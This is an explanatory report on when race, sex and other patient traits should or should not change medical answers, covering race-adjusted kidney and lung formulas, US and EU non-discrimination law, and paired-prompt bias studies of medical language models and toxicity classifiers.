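### Ancestry and genetic risk

Sickle cell disease is a blood disorder that causes anaemia and attacks of severe pain. In the United States, it affects about 1 in 365 Black babies and 1 in 16,300 Hispanic babies. A child gets the disease by inheriting an altered haemoglobin gene from each parent, usually two copies of the sickle cell gene. One copy gives some protection against malaria, so the gene became common where malaria was common, in much of Africa but also in parts of the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India.

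Race is only a rough sign of who carries the sickle cell gene. A white American whose grandparents came from Sicily may carry it, and most Black Americans don't. All US states test newborns for sickle cell disease regardless of race, and since 2022 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists has recommended offering a test for inherited hemoglobin disorders to everyone who is pregnant or planning a pregnancy. A model can reasonably mention sickle cell disease sooner to a Black patient with unexplained attacks of pain. But when US patients ask about carrier testing before having children, prompts that differ only in the patient's race should now get the same answer.

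Vyas and colleagues think race will rarely be a good proxy for genetic differences, because people vary more genetically within racial groups than between them. They give the example of an index that estimates the risk that a donated kidney will fail, and that assigned a higher risk to kidneys from all Black donors. Some doctors proposed replacing race in the index with a test for variants of one gene, *APOL1*, which would distinguish Black donors who have the risky variants from those who don't.

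### Race adjustment in kidney tests

Race adjustment means using a patient's recorded race as an input to a clinical formula or guideline. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity. The best known is the formula for kidney function.

Measuring directly how fast the kidneys filter blood is cumbersome, so doctors estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, so a high level in the blood suggests that the kidneys are failing. Two widely used equations estimated the filtration rate from creatinine level, age and sex, then multiplied the estimate for Black patients by 1.210 in the older equation or 1.159 in the newer one.

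Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same blood tests, age and sex, and the newer equation gives both a filtration rate of 18 before the race factor. The white patient's result stays at 18, while the Black patient's is multiplied by 1.159 and becomes 20.9. US patients can start building up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so only the white patient can start. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025) reports that the adjustment delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

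The developers added the factor because Black people had higher average creatinine levels than white people. One explanation was that they had more muscle, but Vyas and colleagues cited analyses that cast doubt on this. Defenders of the factor warned that dropping it could lead doctors to diagnose and treat kidney disease in Black patients who didn't have it. Vyas and colleagues replied that Black Americans already had higher rates of kidney failure. They argued that as long as the cause of the difference in creatinine was uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice that might reduce inequality.

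In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended a new equation fitted without race. Deleting the race factor from the old equation would have been less accurate. In the data used to check the new equation, the old one had overestimated Black participants' filtration rate by a median of 3.7 units, making their kidneys look healthier than they were. The new one underestimated it by 3.6, making their kidneys look less healthy than they were. For everyone else, the overestimate grew from 0.5 to 3.9. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, gives a more accurate equation without race and reduces the difference between the groups.

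The new equation still includes sex. The older of the two race-adjusted equations multiplied women's results by 0.742, a correction about as large as the one for race. If the creatinine level stays the same, a correct estimate of kidney function must change when a tester changes the patient's sex, but not when the tester changes the patient's race. Before 2021, a model that followed the standard equation would have changed its answer in both cases, so a tester has to record the date of the reference answers.

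### Race adjustment in lung tests

To test the lungs, a doctor measures how much air a patient can blow out in one second and compares this with the amount expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The 2012 international equations for calculating the expected amount had separate values for several racial groups. The values were lower for Black patients than for white ones, so the same result could count as normal for a Black patient and abnormal for a white one.

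Average lung volumes differ between racial groups, and doctors have often used separate reference values for each group. Separate values prevent doctors from diagnosing disease in healthy people if smaller average volumes are harmless, but they treat damage as normal if pollution, dangerous jobs or poverty cause the difference. In 2022, researchers published a single standard that averages across the groups, and the American and European lung societies now recommend it for everyone.

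Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that the new standard still involves an assumption about what causes the gap between the old expected values for Black and white patients, even though race is no longer an input. In US survey data, they found that the expected value for Black patients had moved 62% of the way towards the old value for white patients. Using the equation therefore amounts to assuming that social and environmental exposures cause 62% of the gap, although nobody chose or measured that figure.

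An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a patient blows out 2.25 litres, and take 80% of the expected value as a simplified cut-off:

| Standard | Expected | Patient's share of expected |
|---|---|---|
| Old value for Black patients | 2.60 litres | 87% |
| New value for everyone | 2.85 litres | 79% |
| Old value for white patients | 3.00 litres | 75% |

Under the new standard, a Black patient's result changes from normal to low and a white patient's result rises from 75% to 79%. The new standard still misses some damage in Black patients if exposures cause more than 62% of the gap, and it labels some healthy lungs as impaired if they cause less.

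Whether a lower result helps or harms a patient also depends on its use. It can lead to treatment or disability payments, but it can also rule someone out of a job as a firefighter. In 1978, the US workplace safety agency required a racial scaling factor in its cotton dust standard to stop employers from rejecting Black applicants. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, argued for ending race-based evaluation of lung damage from work. A tester who writes a lung pair should therefore say what the result is for, because advice that doesn't account for this may help a patient seeking treatment but hurt one seeking work.

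### The case against race adjustment, and one in favour

Vyas and colleagues object to many other formulas. A heart failure score added three points for any patient who was not Black. This made Black patients appear to be at lower risk and could direct care away from them, and the American Heart Association gave no reason for the adjustment. A calculator for kidney stones also gave Black patients a lower score, but when other researchers checked it on new patients, race did not predict stones. A third calculator, for the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, lowered the estimate for Black and Hispanic women but left out marital status and type of insurance, which also correlated with success in the underlying study.

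Race adjustments are also hard to apply to patients of mixed ancestry. Vyas and colleagues raise two questions that guidelines didn't cover: whether a doctor should adjust the kidney result of someone with a white mother and a Black father, and whether a Black Hispanic woman should get two deductions in the birth calculator.

They don't want doctors to ignore race, and they accept its use in descriptive statistics. For a formula that guides care, they propose three questions:

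1. Does robust evidence support the adjustment?
2. Is there a plausible causal mechanism that justifies it?
3. Would it relieve or worsen health inequities?

Zink and colleagues describe a race adjustment that may be justified. A formula for cancer risk relies on family history, but doctors record family history less reliably for some racial groups. A record of no family history is less reassuring for patients in those groups, because a relative may have had cancer that nobody recorded. A formula that omits race has to treat the record as equally reliable for everyone.

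They tested this on 77,836 adults, recruited mainly at community health centres in 12 southeastern US states. Black participants developed colorectal cancer slightly more often than white participants, but fewer of them reported a family history of it (5.9% compared with 8.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% for white participants but made no measurable difference for Black participants.

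Zink and colleagues then built two risk formulas, one with race and one without. The formula without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. The formula with race could weight family history differently in each group, and its predictions were closer to the actual rates in both. Black participants made up 74.4% of the higher-risk half when the formula included race and 66.1% when it didn't, so dropping race could have meant less screening for them.

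Adding race to the formula barely improved its ranking of individuals by risk. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score for Black participants rose from 0.608 to 0.611. The main benefit was a more accurate overall level of predicted risk for each group, which matters if doctors offer screening to people whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level.

Race adjustment helped here because the formula's input was poor. Zink and colleagues caution that it may not help if the outcome in the training data is biased. In the earlier scan example, if doctors have missed most cases in group B, a formula that includes group will predict low risk for group B. Deciding whether race belongs in a formula therefore requires knowing whether the inputs or the outcomes are less accurate, and for which group. Better records would remove the need for this adjustment, and Zink and colleagues also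 call for improving the data.

If a Black patient and a white patient both have no recorded family history, the more accurate of the two formulas predicts a higher risk for the Black patient. An ordinary swap test would count that difference as unfair.

### Where guidelines stand in 2026

Medical societies have removed race from several formulas and kept it in others. The table lists the uses of race that Vyas and colleagues describe and their status in May 2026, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi report it. The heart disease entry refers to the earlier US risk equations.

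| Formula | How it used race | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Higher results for Black patients | Race removed |
| Lung function | Different expected values by group | One standard for everyone |
| Heart disease risk | Separate equations for Black and white adults | Race removed |
| Vaginal birth after caesarean | Lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Race removed |
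| Bone fracture risk (US) | Black women's risk multiplied by 0.43 | Race kept |
| Thoracic surgery risk | Higher risk of death for Black patients in some heart operations | Race kept |

The new calculator for births after a caesarean, which leaves out race, is about as accurate as the old one, according to *Reassessing race-based clinical prediction tools*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. For fractures and thoracic surgery, medical societies decided that removing race would reduce accuracy too much and that this would be unfair to underserved groups.

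Some treatment advice also still depends on race. In 2005, the FDA approved a combination of two heart failure drugs specifically for Black patients, after a trial in people who identified as Black found that it reduced deaths. The main US heart failure guideline of 2022 still recommended it for Black patients with more severe symptoms. A tester therefore can't assume that every racial difference in a medical answer is out of date, and has to take the reference answer from the current guideline for the condition.

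### What should stay the same

All these reasons concern which diseases a doctor considers, which tests to order, how to read the results and what dose to give. They don't justify differences in respect, in whether the doctor believes a patient's account of pain, or in how carefully the doctor explains a decision. Consider another invented pair:

> A 34-year-old **Black / white** man with a broken wrist rates his pain at 8 out of 10 and asks for something stronger than paracetamol.

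Race doesn't change how much a broken wrist hurts or which painkiller is suitable. Two men with the same fracture who differ only in race should get the same pain relief and the same questions about allergies, other drugs and past addiction. Group addiction rates don't justify a model raising addiction only with a Black patient, because a doctor can ask both patients directly.

Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) asked white US medical students and trainee doctors about supposed biological differences between Black and white people. About half endorsed at least one false belief, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and made less accurate treatment recommendations. Language models learn from human writing, which is one reason researchers test medical models on pain.

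A model may need to adapt an explanation to the patient, but it should base the change on something the patient has said or shown. A doctor will use simpler words for a seven-year-old than for an adult. An 80-year-old who asks how a drug works should get as full an answer as a 40-year-old, unless the older patient wants a shorter one. Tone should also depend on what the patient has said or shown, and a model can warn a woman about a risk in pregnancy without calling her anxious.

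The two kinds of difference can occur in one reply. For the 58-year-old with chest pain and black stools, a model may apply a lower troponin limit to a woman than to a man. It should still tell both to call an ambulance, with equal urgency.

### What the law requires

US law has a rule on such tools, at section 92.210 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024). It applies to health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most hospitals, and it has three parts:

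- They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of such tools.
- They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input.
- For each tool they identify, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

According to the government's explanation in the Federal Register (2024), the rule covers both AI and paper flowcharts that support clinical decisions, but not tools used only for billing or scheduling. What counts as a reasonable effort depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, so regulators would expect more from a large hospital than from a small practice.

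The rule doesn't require identical outputs or ban the use of protected attributes. The explanation calls race "highly suspect" as an input but says that age is more likely to have a clinical purpose, which a hospital can show with evidence. As an example for race, it says a hospital could comply by switching to the version of the kidney equation that leaves race out. Hospitals may also use tools that identify and address health disparities, as long as this use isn't discriminatory itself. The formula that Zink and colleagues tested might qualify, though regulators judge each case separately.

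It's less clear how the duty to identify tools applies to a language model than to a calculator. A hospital can check whether race is among a calculator's inputs, but a language model reads the whole note and may infer a patient's race from details that don't state it. The government doesn't require hospitals to identify every tool that measures race indirectly, but it advises caution with tools known to do so.

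The duties to identify tools and reduce risk took effect on May 1, 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, 2025). In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider regulation that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions the court listed, and a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirmed that the other provisions remain in force.

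Enforcement against racial discrimination may still weaken. In July 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights law. This liability had covered policies that harm a group without any intent to discriminate. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The change doesn't alter section 92.210, which belongs to a different set of regulations. But the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* points out that the health law behind section 92.210 was also built on the disparate-impact model. If regulators require proof of intent there too, a biased tool that a hospital adopted in good faith would be harder to challenge.

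The European Union gives developers more of the responsibility. Its AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in medical devices that need outside assessment as high-risk, and requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

A 2004 EU directive prohibits sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Its preamble states that differences in healthcare are not discrimination if they result from physical differences between the sexes, because the patients are then not in comparable situations. The EU's 2000 directive on racial equality also covers healthcare, but its preamble contains no such allowance and rejects theories that separate human races exist.

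## What have paired tests of medical language models found?

Most paired tests of medical language models have found differences between demographic groups, but many of the testers never checked whether the right answer was the same for both versions in a pair. In some studies doctors judge this for each pair, while in others the researchers assume the right answers are the same throughout the test.

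### Asking raters whether the answers should differ

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, left the decision to raters. They released EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to provoke biased answers. Two of the sets contain counterfactual pairs. Physicians and experts in health equity, the field that studies unfair differences in health, answered three questions about each pair:

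1. Should the ideal answers to the two questions differ?
2. Do the model's actual answers differ in content, syntax or structure?
3. Do the two answers together show bias?

A rater therefore has to decide whether a pair is invariant or dependent before judging the model. The third question is necessary because the first two don't settle the matter:

| | Actual answers match | Actual answers differ |
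|---|---|---|
| **Ideal answers match** | Fine, unless both are wrong | Possible bias |
| **Ideal answers differ** | Possible bias, because the model ignored a relevant fact | Fine, unless they differ in the wrong way |

The researchers wrote 123 pairs by hand and had Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, generate another 200. The handwritten pairs vary the patient's race, sex, gender, other illnesses or location. Some of these pairs should get the same answer, such as those that ask for a calculation of kidney function for patients of different races. Others can need different answers, because moving a patient to another country can change the most likely diagnosis.

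Med-PaLM 2 also answered the questions. On the handwritten pairs, physicians reported bias 12.7% of the time and equity experts 18.3%. When raters thought the ideal answers were the same, they reported more bias if the actual answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the rate of reported bias was not clearly related to how similar the actual answers were. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that the questions need refinement for such pairs.

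The equity experts were also more likely than the physicians to say that the ideal answers should differ. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that physicians may focus on biological explanations of health, while equity experts also consider social and historical ones. For example, an equity expert might want advice for a poor patient to mention free clinics. The share of pairs judged to need different answers therefore depends partly on whom the tester asks.

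Both the physicians and the equity experts overlooked errors. Med-PaLM 2 answered nine questions from an earlier study of racial misconceptions, and one answer repeated the false belief that Black and white people have skin of different thickness. Only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged that answer. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended kidney equations with a race factor. The raters spent a median of about a minute on each item, so they probably had little time to look anything up, and the reported rates of bias may be too low.

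Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, asked three palliative care doctors the same three questions. Their 84 pairs compare a white patient with a Black, Asian or Hispanic one, a 30-year-old with someone over 75, or a patient with cancer with one who has another illness, such as dementia. Some pairs change several of these traits at once. GPT-4o answered the questions in July 2024.

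The doctors said in 91% of their judgements that the ideal answers should not differ. Most of the actual answers differed in content, but the doctors reported bias in only 26% of their judgements, so they must have considered many of the differences harmless.

One pair asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who is either white or Hispanic. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both. For the Hispanic patient, it added that the doctor should consider cultural factors and address any fear of addiction. All three doctors called this a stereotype, and two thought it could lead someone to withhold opioids. The reply about the white patient also mentioned addiction, but only to suggest that the doctor check for a history of it, so a search for words about addiction would have missed the difference.

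The 91% figure may hide disagreement about what counts as a different answer. Another pair uses the same question for a 30-year-old and a 90-year-old. Both should get opioids, but doctors usually start frail older patients on a lower dose. A doctor who considers only whether to prescribe will say the ideal answers match, while one who considers the dose may say they differ.

The three doctors all said "should not differ" for 67 of the 84 pairs, or 80%. But three people who each gave that answer at random 91% of the time would all give it for about 75% of the pairs ($0.91^3$). The doctors agreed that exceptions were rare but disagreed about which pairs were exceptions.

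The same problem affects the rate of bias. The middle column shows what three doctors would produce if each flagged 26% of the pairs at random:

| Rule for counting a pair as biased | Expected by chance | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor flags it | 60% | 57% |
| At least two doctors flag it | 17% | 15% |

Akhras and colleagues prefer the first rule, because any doctor's concern could matter in practice. But the table gives little reason to think the doctors were detecting the same thing. The opioid pair, which all three doctors flagged for the same reason, is better evidence than the overall rate.

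Akhras and colleagues also ran every prompt three more times, and the replies kept nearly the same meaning, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. But adding one sentence to a reply barely changes this score, so the high average doesn't show that the remark about addiction would recur.

### Emergency cases, where researchers assume the answers match

Most earlier researchers didn't ask anyone whether the answers should match across groups. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and counted 22 that found bias. But they defined bias as any systematic variation in a model's outputs by group, which would include correct differences. In their summary table, they also describe four of the studies as finding little or no bias, which doesn't fit the count of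 22. In one of the better-known positive results, Zack and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4, which is now several generations old, recommended advanced imaging less often for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

The largest test of this kind used emergency cases. In its first version, reported in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2024), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 500 cases, each written in 24 ways. One left out the patient's background, and each of the others named a group. The models answered questions about urgency, further tests, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. The final version used 1,000 cases with 32 patient backgrounds and produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the medical school that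 led the research. AIM Research's *Not All Patients Are Equal in the Eyes of AI* reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic.

The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. They more often directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as for other groups, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

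The difference by income is hard to defend on medical grounds. Being poor doesn't make a scan less likely to find the cause of a headache. A doctor might discuss the cost with a patient, but shouldn't recommend against testing because of it.

The mental health recommendations are more debatable. Surveys find higher average rates of depression among LGBTQIA+ people, so someone who thinks doctors should use base rates could defend some difference. This defence is much weaker for a patient with a broken wrist than for one who can't sleep, and an overall ratio of six or seven doesn't show how much of the difference came from cases like the broken wrist. A hospital may also have good reason to admit an unhoused patient who has nowhere to recover, but homelessness is no reason for an invasive procedure.

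Another approach is to choose cases in which the patient's background shouldn't matter. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, used 19 cases considered to have little or no connection with patients' social characteristics. It varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and ran each prompt 25 times. Using such cases makes it easier to justify expecting equal answers for patients with different levels of education. This works less well for sex, because the cases include abdominal pain, which in a woman may come from an ectopic pregnancy.

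In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied triage, in which staff decide how urgently each patient needs care, on a scale from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent). They started with records from 205 real emergency patients, removed those with too much missing information, and made 12 versions of each remaining record, covering two sexes and six racial groups. They explicitly assumed that a patient's priority should be the same in all 12 versions, because the triage guidelines contain no explicit rules based on demographics. But they acknowledge that sex in particular may sometimes justify a different priority.

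Five of the seven models gave significantly different priorities by race, and three of those also did so by sex. GPT-4o mini had the largest gap, about two-thirds of a level, with averages of 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. Lee and colleagues describe white men as the least preferred group across all the models, but their published averages show this for only three of the seven. The other four gave the lowest priority to American Indian, Black or Native Hawaiian patients.

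Asking GPT-4o mini to reason step by step reduced the gap between its highest- and lowest-priority groups from 0.66 to 0.23. Neither OpenAI's o3-mini, which is trained to reason before answering, nor Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a significant difference between groups.

o3-mini treated demographic groups equally, but it was not accurate. On a separate set of 1,000 real cases, it chose the same priority as the hospital's nurses only 49% of the time and rated 43% of the patients as less urgent than the nurses had. Nurses sometimes make mistakes too, and on Korean records whose priorities experts had checked, o3-mini agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Still, a hospital that chose a model by its demographic gaps alone could leave many patients waiting too long.

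### Is a changed diagnosis prejudice or a base rate?

In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4, to name a single diagnosis for each of 1,152 short patient descriptions. Half describe clear cases of anorexia nervosa, with strict limits on food, serious weight loss and a fear of gaining weight. The other half are vaguer and could fit several diagnoses. The opening lines vary the patient's sex, race, age, income, command of English and place of residence, while the clinical text stays the same word for word.

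In the clear cases, nearly every answer was anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the answers depended heavily on the opening lines:

| Patients | Diagnosed with anorexia | Diagnosed with depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (of Latin American descent) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Men, all races | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Women, all races | 17.5% | 37.4% |

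The models diagnosed Asian patients with anorexia 46.4% of the time. Otherwise, they named other conditions, such as a disorder in which people avoid food without worrying about their weight. Run-to-run variation can't explain gaps this large. When McCalla and colleagues repeated 192 cases on eight of the models with a slightly different randomness setting, 97.5% of the diagnoses stayed the same.

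In McCalla and colleagues' study, 62% of Black patients got a diagnosis of depression, 2.5 times the 24.8% of white patients who did. The study reports that Black patients were over six times more likely to get the diagnosis, but that figure compares odds.

The higher overall rate of depression diagnoses for Black patients comes entirely from the women. When McCalla and colleagues let the effect of race differ by sex, Black men had only about half the odds of a depression diagnosis that white men had. White women were never diagnosed with depression in 720 answers. The study had equal numbers of men and women, so white men must have been diagnosed with it about half the time.

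Could real base rates explain such results? A forced-choice test can turn a tiny difference in base rates into a huge difference in answers. Suppose a patient's symptoms are ten times as common in anorexia as in depression. In group A, depression is 9 times as common as anorexia, and in group B it is 11 times as common. Assume for simplicity that no other diagnosis is possible. By Bayes' rule:

| | Group A | Group B |
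|---|---|---|
| Odds of depression against anorexia | 9/10 = 0.9 | 11/10 = 1.1 |
| Probability of depression | 47% | 52% |
| Most likely diagnosis | Anorexia | Depression |

A model that always names the most likely diagnosis will answer "anorexia" for everyone in group A and "depression" for everyone in group B. The answers differ completely, although the probabilities differ by only five percentage points. So the size of the gaps in the study doesn't show that the models relied on false beliefs about the groups.

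Anorexia and depression are both more common in women than in men, yet the models diagnosed both less often in women. They gave women some other diagnosis about 45% of the time, compared with 21% for men. No plausible difference in base rates would justify diagnosing depression in half of white men and no white women with the same symptoms. McCalla and colleagues also say that clinical stereotypes don't readily explain the high rate of anorexia diagnoses among Asian patients.

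The lower rates of anorexia among Black and Latine patients are harder to judge. Doctors have long pictured anorexia as an illness of thin, affluent white girls, and they tend to miss it in other people. Medical records may therefore understate how common it is in other groups, and a model that follows those records will miss real cases too.

The study also can't show which patients got the worse diagnosis, because nobody decided on the right diagnosis for each ambiguous case. McCalla and colleagues say that the symptoms primarily fit anorexia. But in one example they publish, the patient is withdrawn, denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and has normal results on a body image assessment. A doctor might well consider depression more likely. If so, the models served Latine patients better than Asian ones in that case. A careful doctor would probably name several possibilities and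 ask more questions, which the models were not allowed to do. McCalla and colleagues accept that this restriction may have exaggerated the differences.

The clear cases can't distinguish prejudice from base rates either, because strong enough evidence outweighs both. But they do show that the models recognised textbook anorexia in patients who don't fit the stereotype. All ten models would have passed a test made up only of textbook cases, so a tester who used only those cases could easily miss a problem.

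### Summaries of the same record

When a model summarises a patient's record, testers can justify expecting equal answers without knowing any base rates, because the record already contains the facts. The summary should report the important ones regardless of who the patient is.

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used the records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority. Rickman removed records that would not describe a comparable situation if the person's gender were changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy or domestic violence. Llama 3, a model from Meta, then rewrote each remaining record with the gender changed, and four models summarised both versions at six lengths.

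Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure, but Google's Gemma showed many. In Gemma's summaries, 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" were about men. Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. It used "complex", often for a medical history, 167 times for men and 105 for women.

Some individual differences could affect care. Gemma's summary of one man's record described his hospital admission after a fall and his treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's version described the fall and "subsequent health complications". Another pair of summaries described the man as having "no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as independent "despite her limitations". A care manager who read only the summaries might reasonably give the man more help.

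These are selected examples, and the average difference was much smaller. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women. The models were small versions released in 2024, so the results don't show how current models summarise records. Rickman did not test whether care managers would make different decisions after reading the summaries.

The study does rule out two other explanations. Gemma might have invented illnesses for men instead of leaving them out for women, so Rickman searched the records and summaries for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, only 18 summaries contained a diagnosis that the record did not, and 11 of those were about women. Rickman also tested the sentiment classifiers on the original records and dropped one that gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the same text, because it could have made even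 a fair model appear biased.

### Edits that should change the answer

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They made demographic edits, which they expected not to change the answer, and clinical edits, which should change it. They used both because a model can give equal answers by ignoring the patient's details.

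For the clinical edits, each model had to make a small, realistic change to the case so that a different answer became correct, and then answer the new question. One successful edit was to a question about the dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The dose depends on body weight, so the model changed the patient's weight from 50 kg to 100 kg and the answer from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In more than half of the failures, the edit left the answer unchanged. For example, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a man with an inflamed bowel, which did not change the expected biopsy result.

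For the demographic edits, the researchers added text such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question. They used two sexes and three racial groups, which gave 5,400 comparisons with the original questions. The answer changed in 1,097 of them, or 20.3%.

| Model | Correct answers | Successful clinical edits | Answers changed by a demographic edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 63.3% | 16.0% |
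| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 24.7% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 10.7% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 18.0% | 59.3% |

The clinical edits reveal differences between models that accuracy alone does not. DeepSeek's model answered nearly as many questions correctly as MiniMax's, but far fewer of its edits succeeded. However, the task mainly tests whether a model can write a suitable edit. Having doctors write the edits and giving every model the same ones would better test whether a model responds properly to changed symptoms.

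The figures for demographic edits are less reliable. Every model had the same number of comparisons, so the six rates in the last column should average 20.3%, but they average 36%. The researchers also did not subtract run-to-run variation.

The added sentences also sometimes made no sense. One question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision, but the edited version began by introducing a 45-year-old white man. A model that changes its answer in such a case may be reacting only to the contradiction. Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call the demographic edits a stress test. Nobody checked whether each of the 150 questions had the same right answer for every group. Language models made all the judgements about plausibility and stereotypes.

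### Which findings depend on a disputed assumption?

A few of these findings show faults in the models, whatever one's view on when outputs should differ between groups. Gemma's summaries are the clearest example, because doctors need to know that a patient had delirium and a chest infection whether or not they should consider the patient's sex. The link between income and scans is nearly as clear, because nobody claims that richer patients need scans more than poorer patients with the same symptoms.

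The racial differences in triage are also hard to defend, because GPT-4o mini gave the highest priority to Native Hawaiian women and GPT-4o gave it to Hispanic men. Even if race did affect how urgently these patients needed care, at most one model could be right about which group to see first. The difference between white men and white women in the eating disorder study is equally hard to defend.

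Other findings count as unfairness only if one accepts a further assumption:

| Finding | What one has to assume |
|---|---|
| Three models gave women higher priority than men in triage | Sex doesn't affect how urgent these cases were |
| Models recommended more mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients | Doctors shouldn't use group rates to decide whom to assess |
| Models diagnosed anorexia less often in Black and Latine patients | Real base rates don't explain the difference, or shouldn't count |
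| Doctors found bias in 26% of their judgements of palliative care answers | Unrequested advice about a patient's culture is a stereotype, not help |
| Demographic edits changed 20.3% of exam answers | None of the 150 questions depends on race or sex |

Doctors could check the assumptions about triage and exam questions by writing a reference answer for each version of a case. Better data on how common anorexia is would help with the third finding. The assumptions about mental health assessments and cultural advice depend partly on values, so doctors who agree on the medical facts may still give different answers.

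## What happens to a model that is pushed to treat all groups alike?

A developer who finds a counterfactual gap can train the model to close it or tell the model to be unbiased. Closing the gap is an improvement on invariant pairs, but it makes the model give wrong answers on dependent pairs. Experiments since 2018 suggest that it is hard to get the improvement without the errors.

### Equal scores from a toxicity classifier

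Garg and colleagues tried three ways of closing the gap in their toxicity classifier, all of which rely on a list of identity terms. They used 35 terms in training and held back 12 others to see whether the effect would extend to terms not used in training.

Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder before the classifier reads the comment. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become identical, so they must get the same score. Both scored 0.61, so at a cut-off of 0.5 the classifier flagged two harmless sentences, whereas before it had flagged only one.

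Augmentation adds altered copies of the training comments and gives each copy the label of its original. If raters marked "My neighbour is gay" as harmless, the classifier also learns that "My neighbour is straight" is harmless. The copied label can be wrong when the right label depends on which group the comment names. If raters marked "That's so gay" as toxic, then "That's so straight" is also added to the training data as toxic.

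Logit pairing penalises the classifier for scoring the two halves of a pair differently. The logit $g(x)$ is the log-odds of the score $f(x)$, and training minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary penalty for a score that is far from the correct label $y$. The second term sums the average difference in logits between each comment and its altered copies, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term.

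Suppose again that "That's so gay" scores 0.7 and "That's so straight" scores 0.1. The ordinary penalty for the insult is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36. The two logits are 0.85 and −2.20, so with $\lambda = 5$ the pairing penalty is about 15.2. If both scores move to 0.4, the ordinary penalty rises to 0.92 and the pairing penalty falls to zero. The total drops from 15.6 to 0.9, even though the classifier now lets the insult through. Moving both scores to 0.7 would lower the total further for this comment, but it would raise the penalty on harmless comments that contain either word.

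The table shows the counterfactual gaps after training:

| Method | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | Harmless comments, held-back terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Logit pairing on harmless comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.095 |

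Logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the 35 terms used in training. The gap barely changed for terms held back from training, so the classifier had mostly learned to treat those 35 terms alike.

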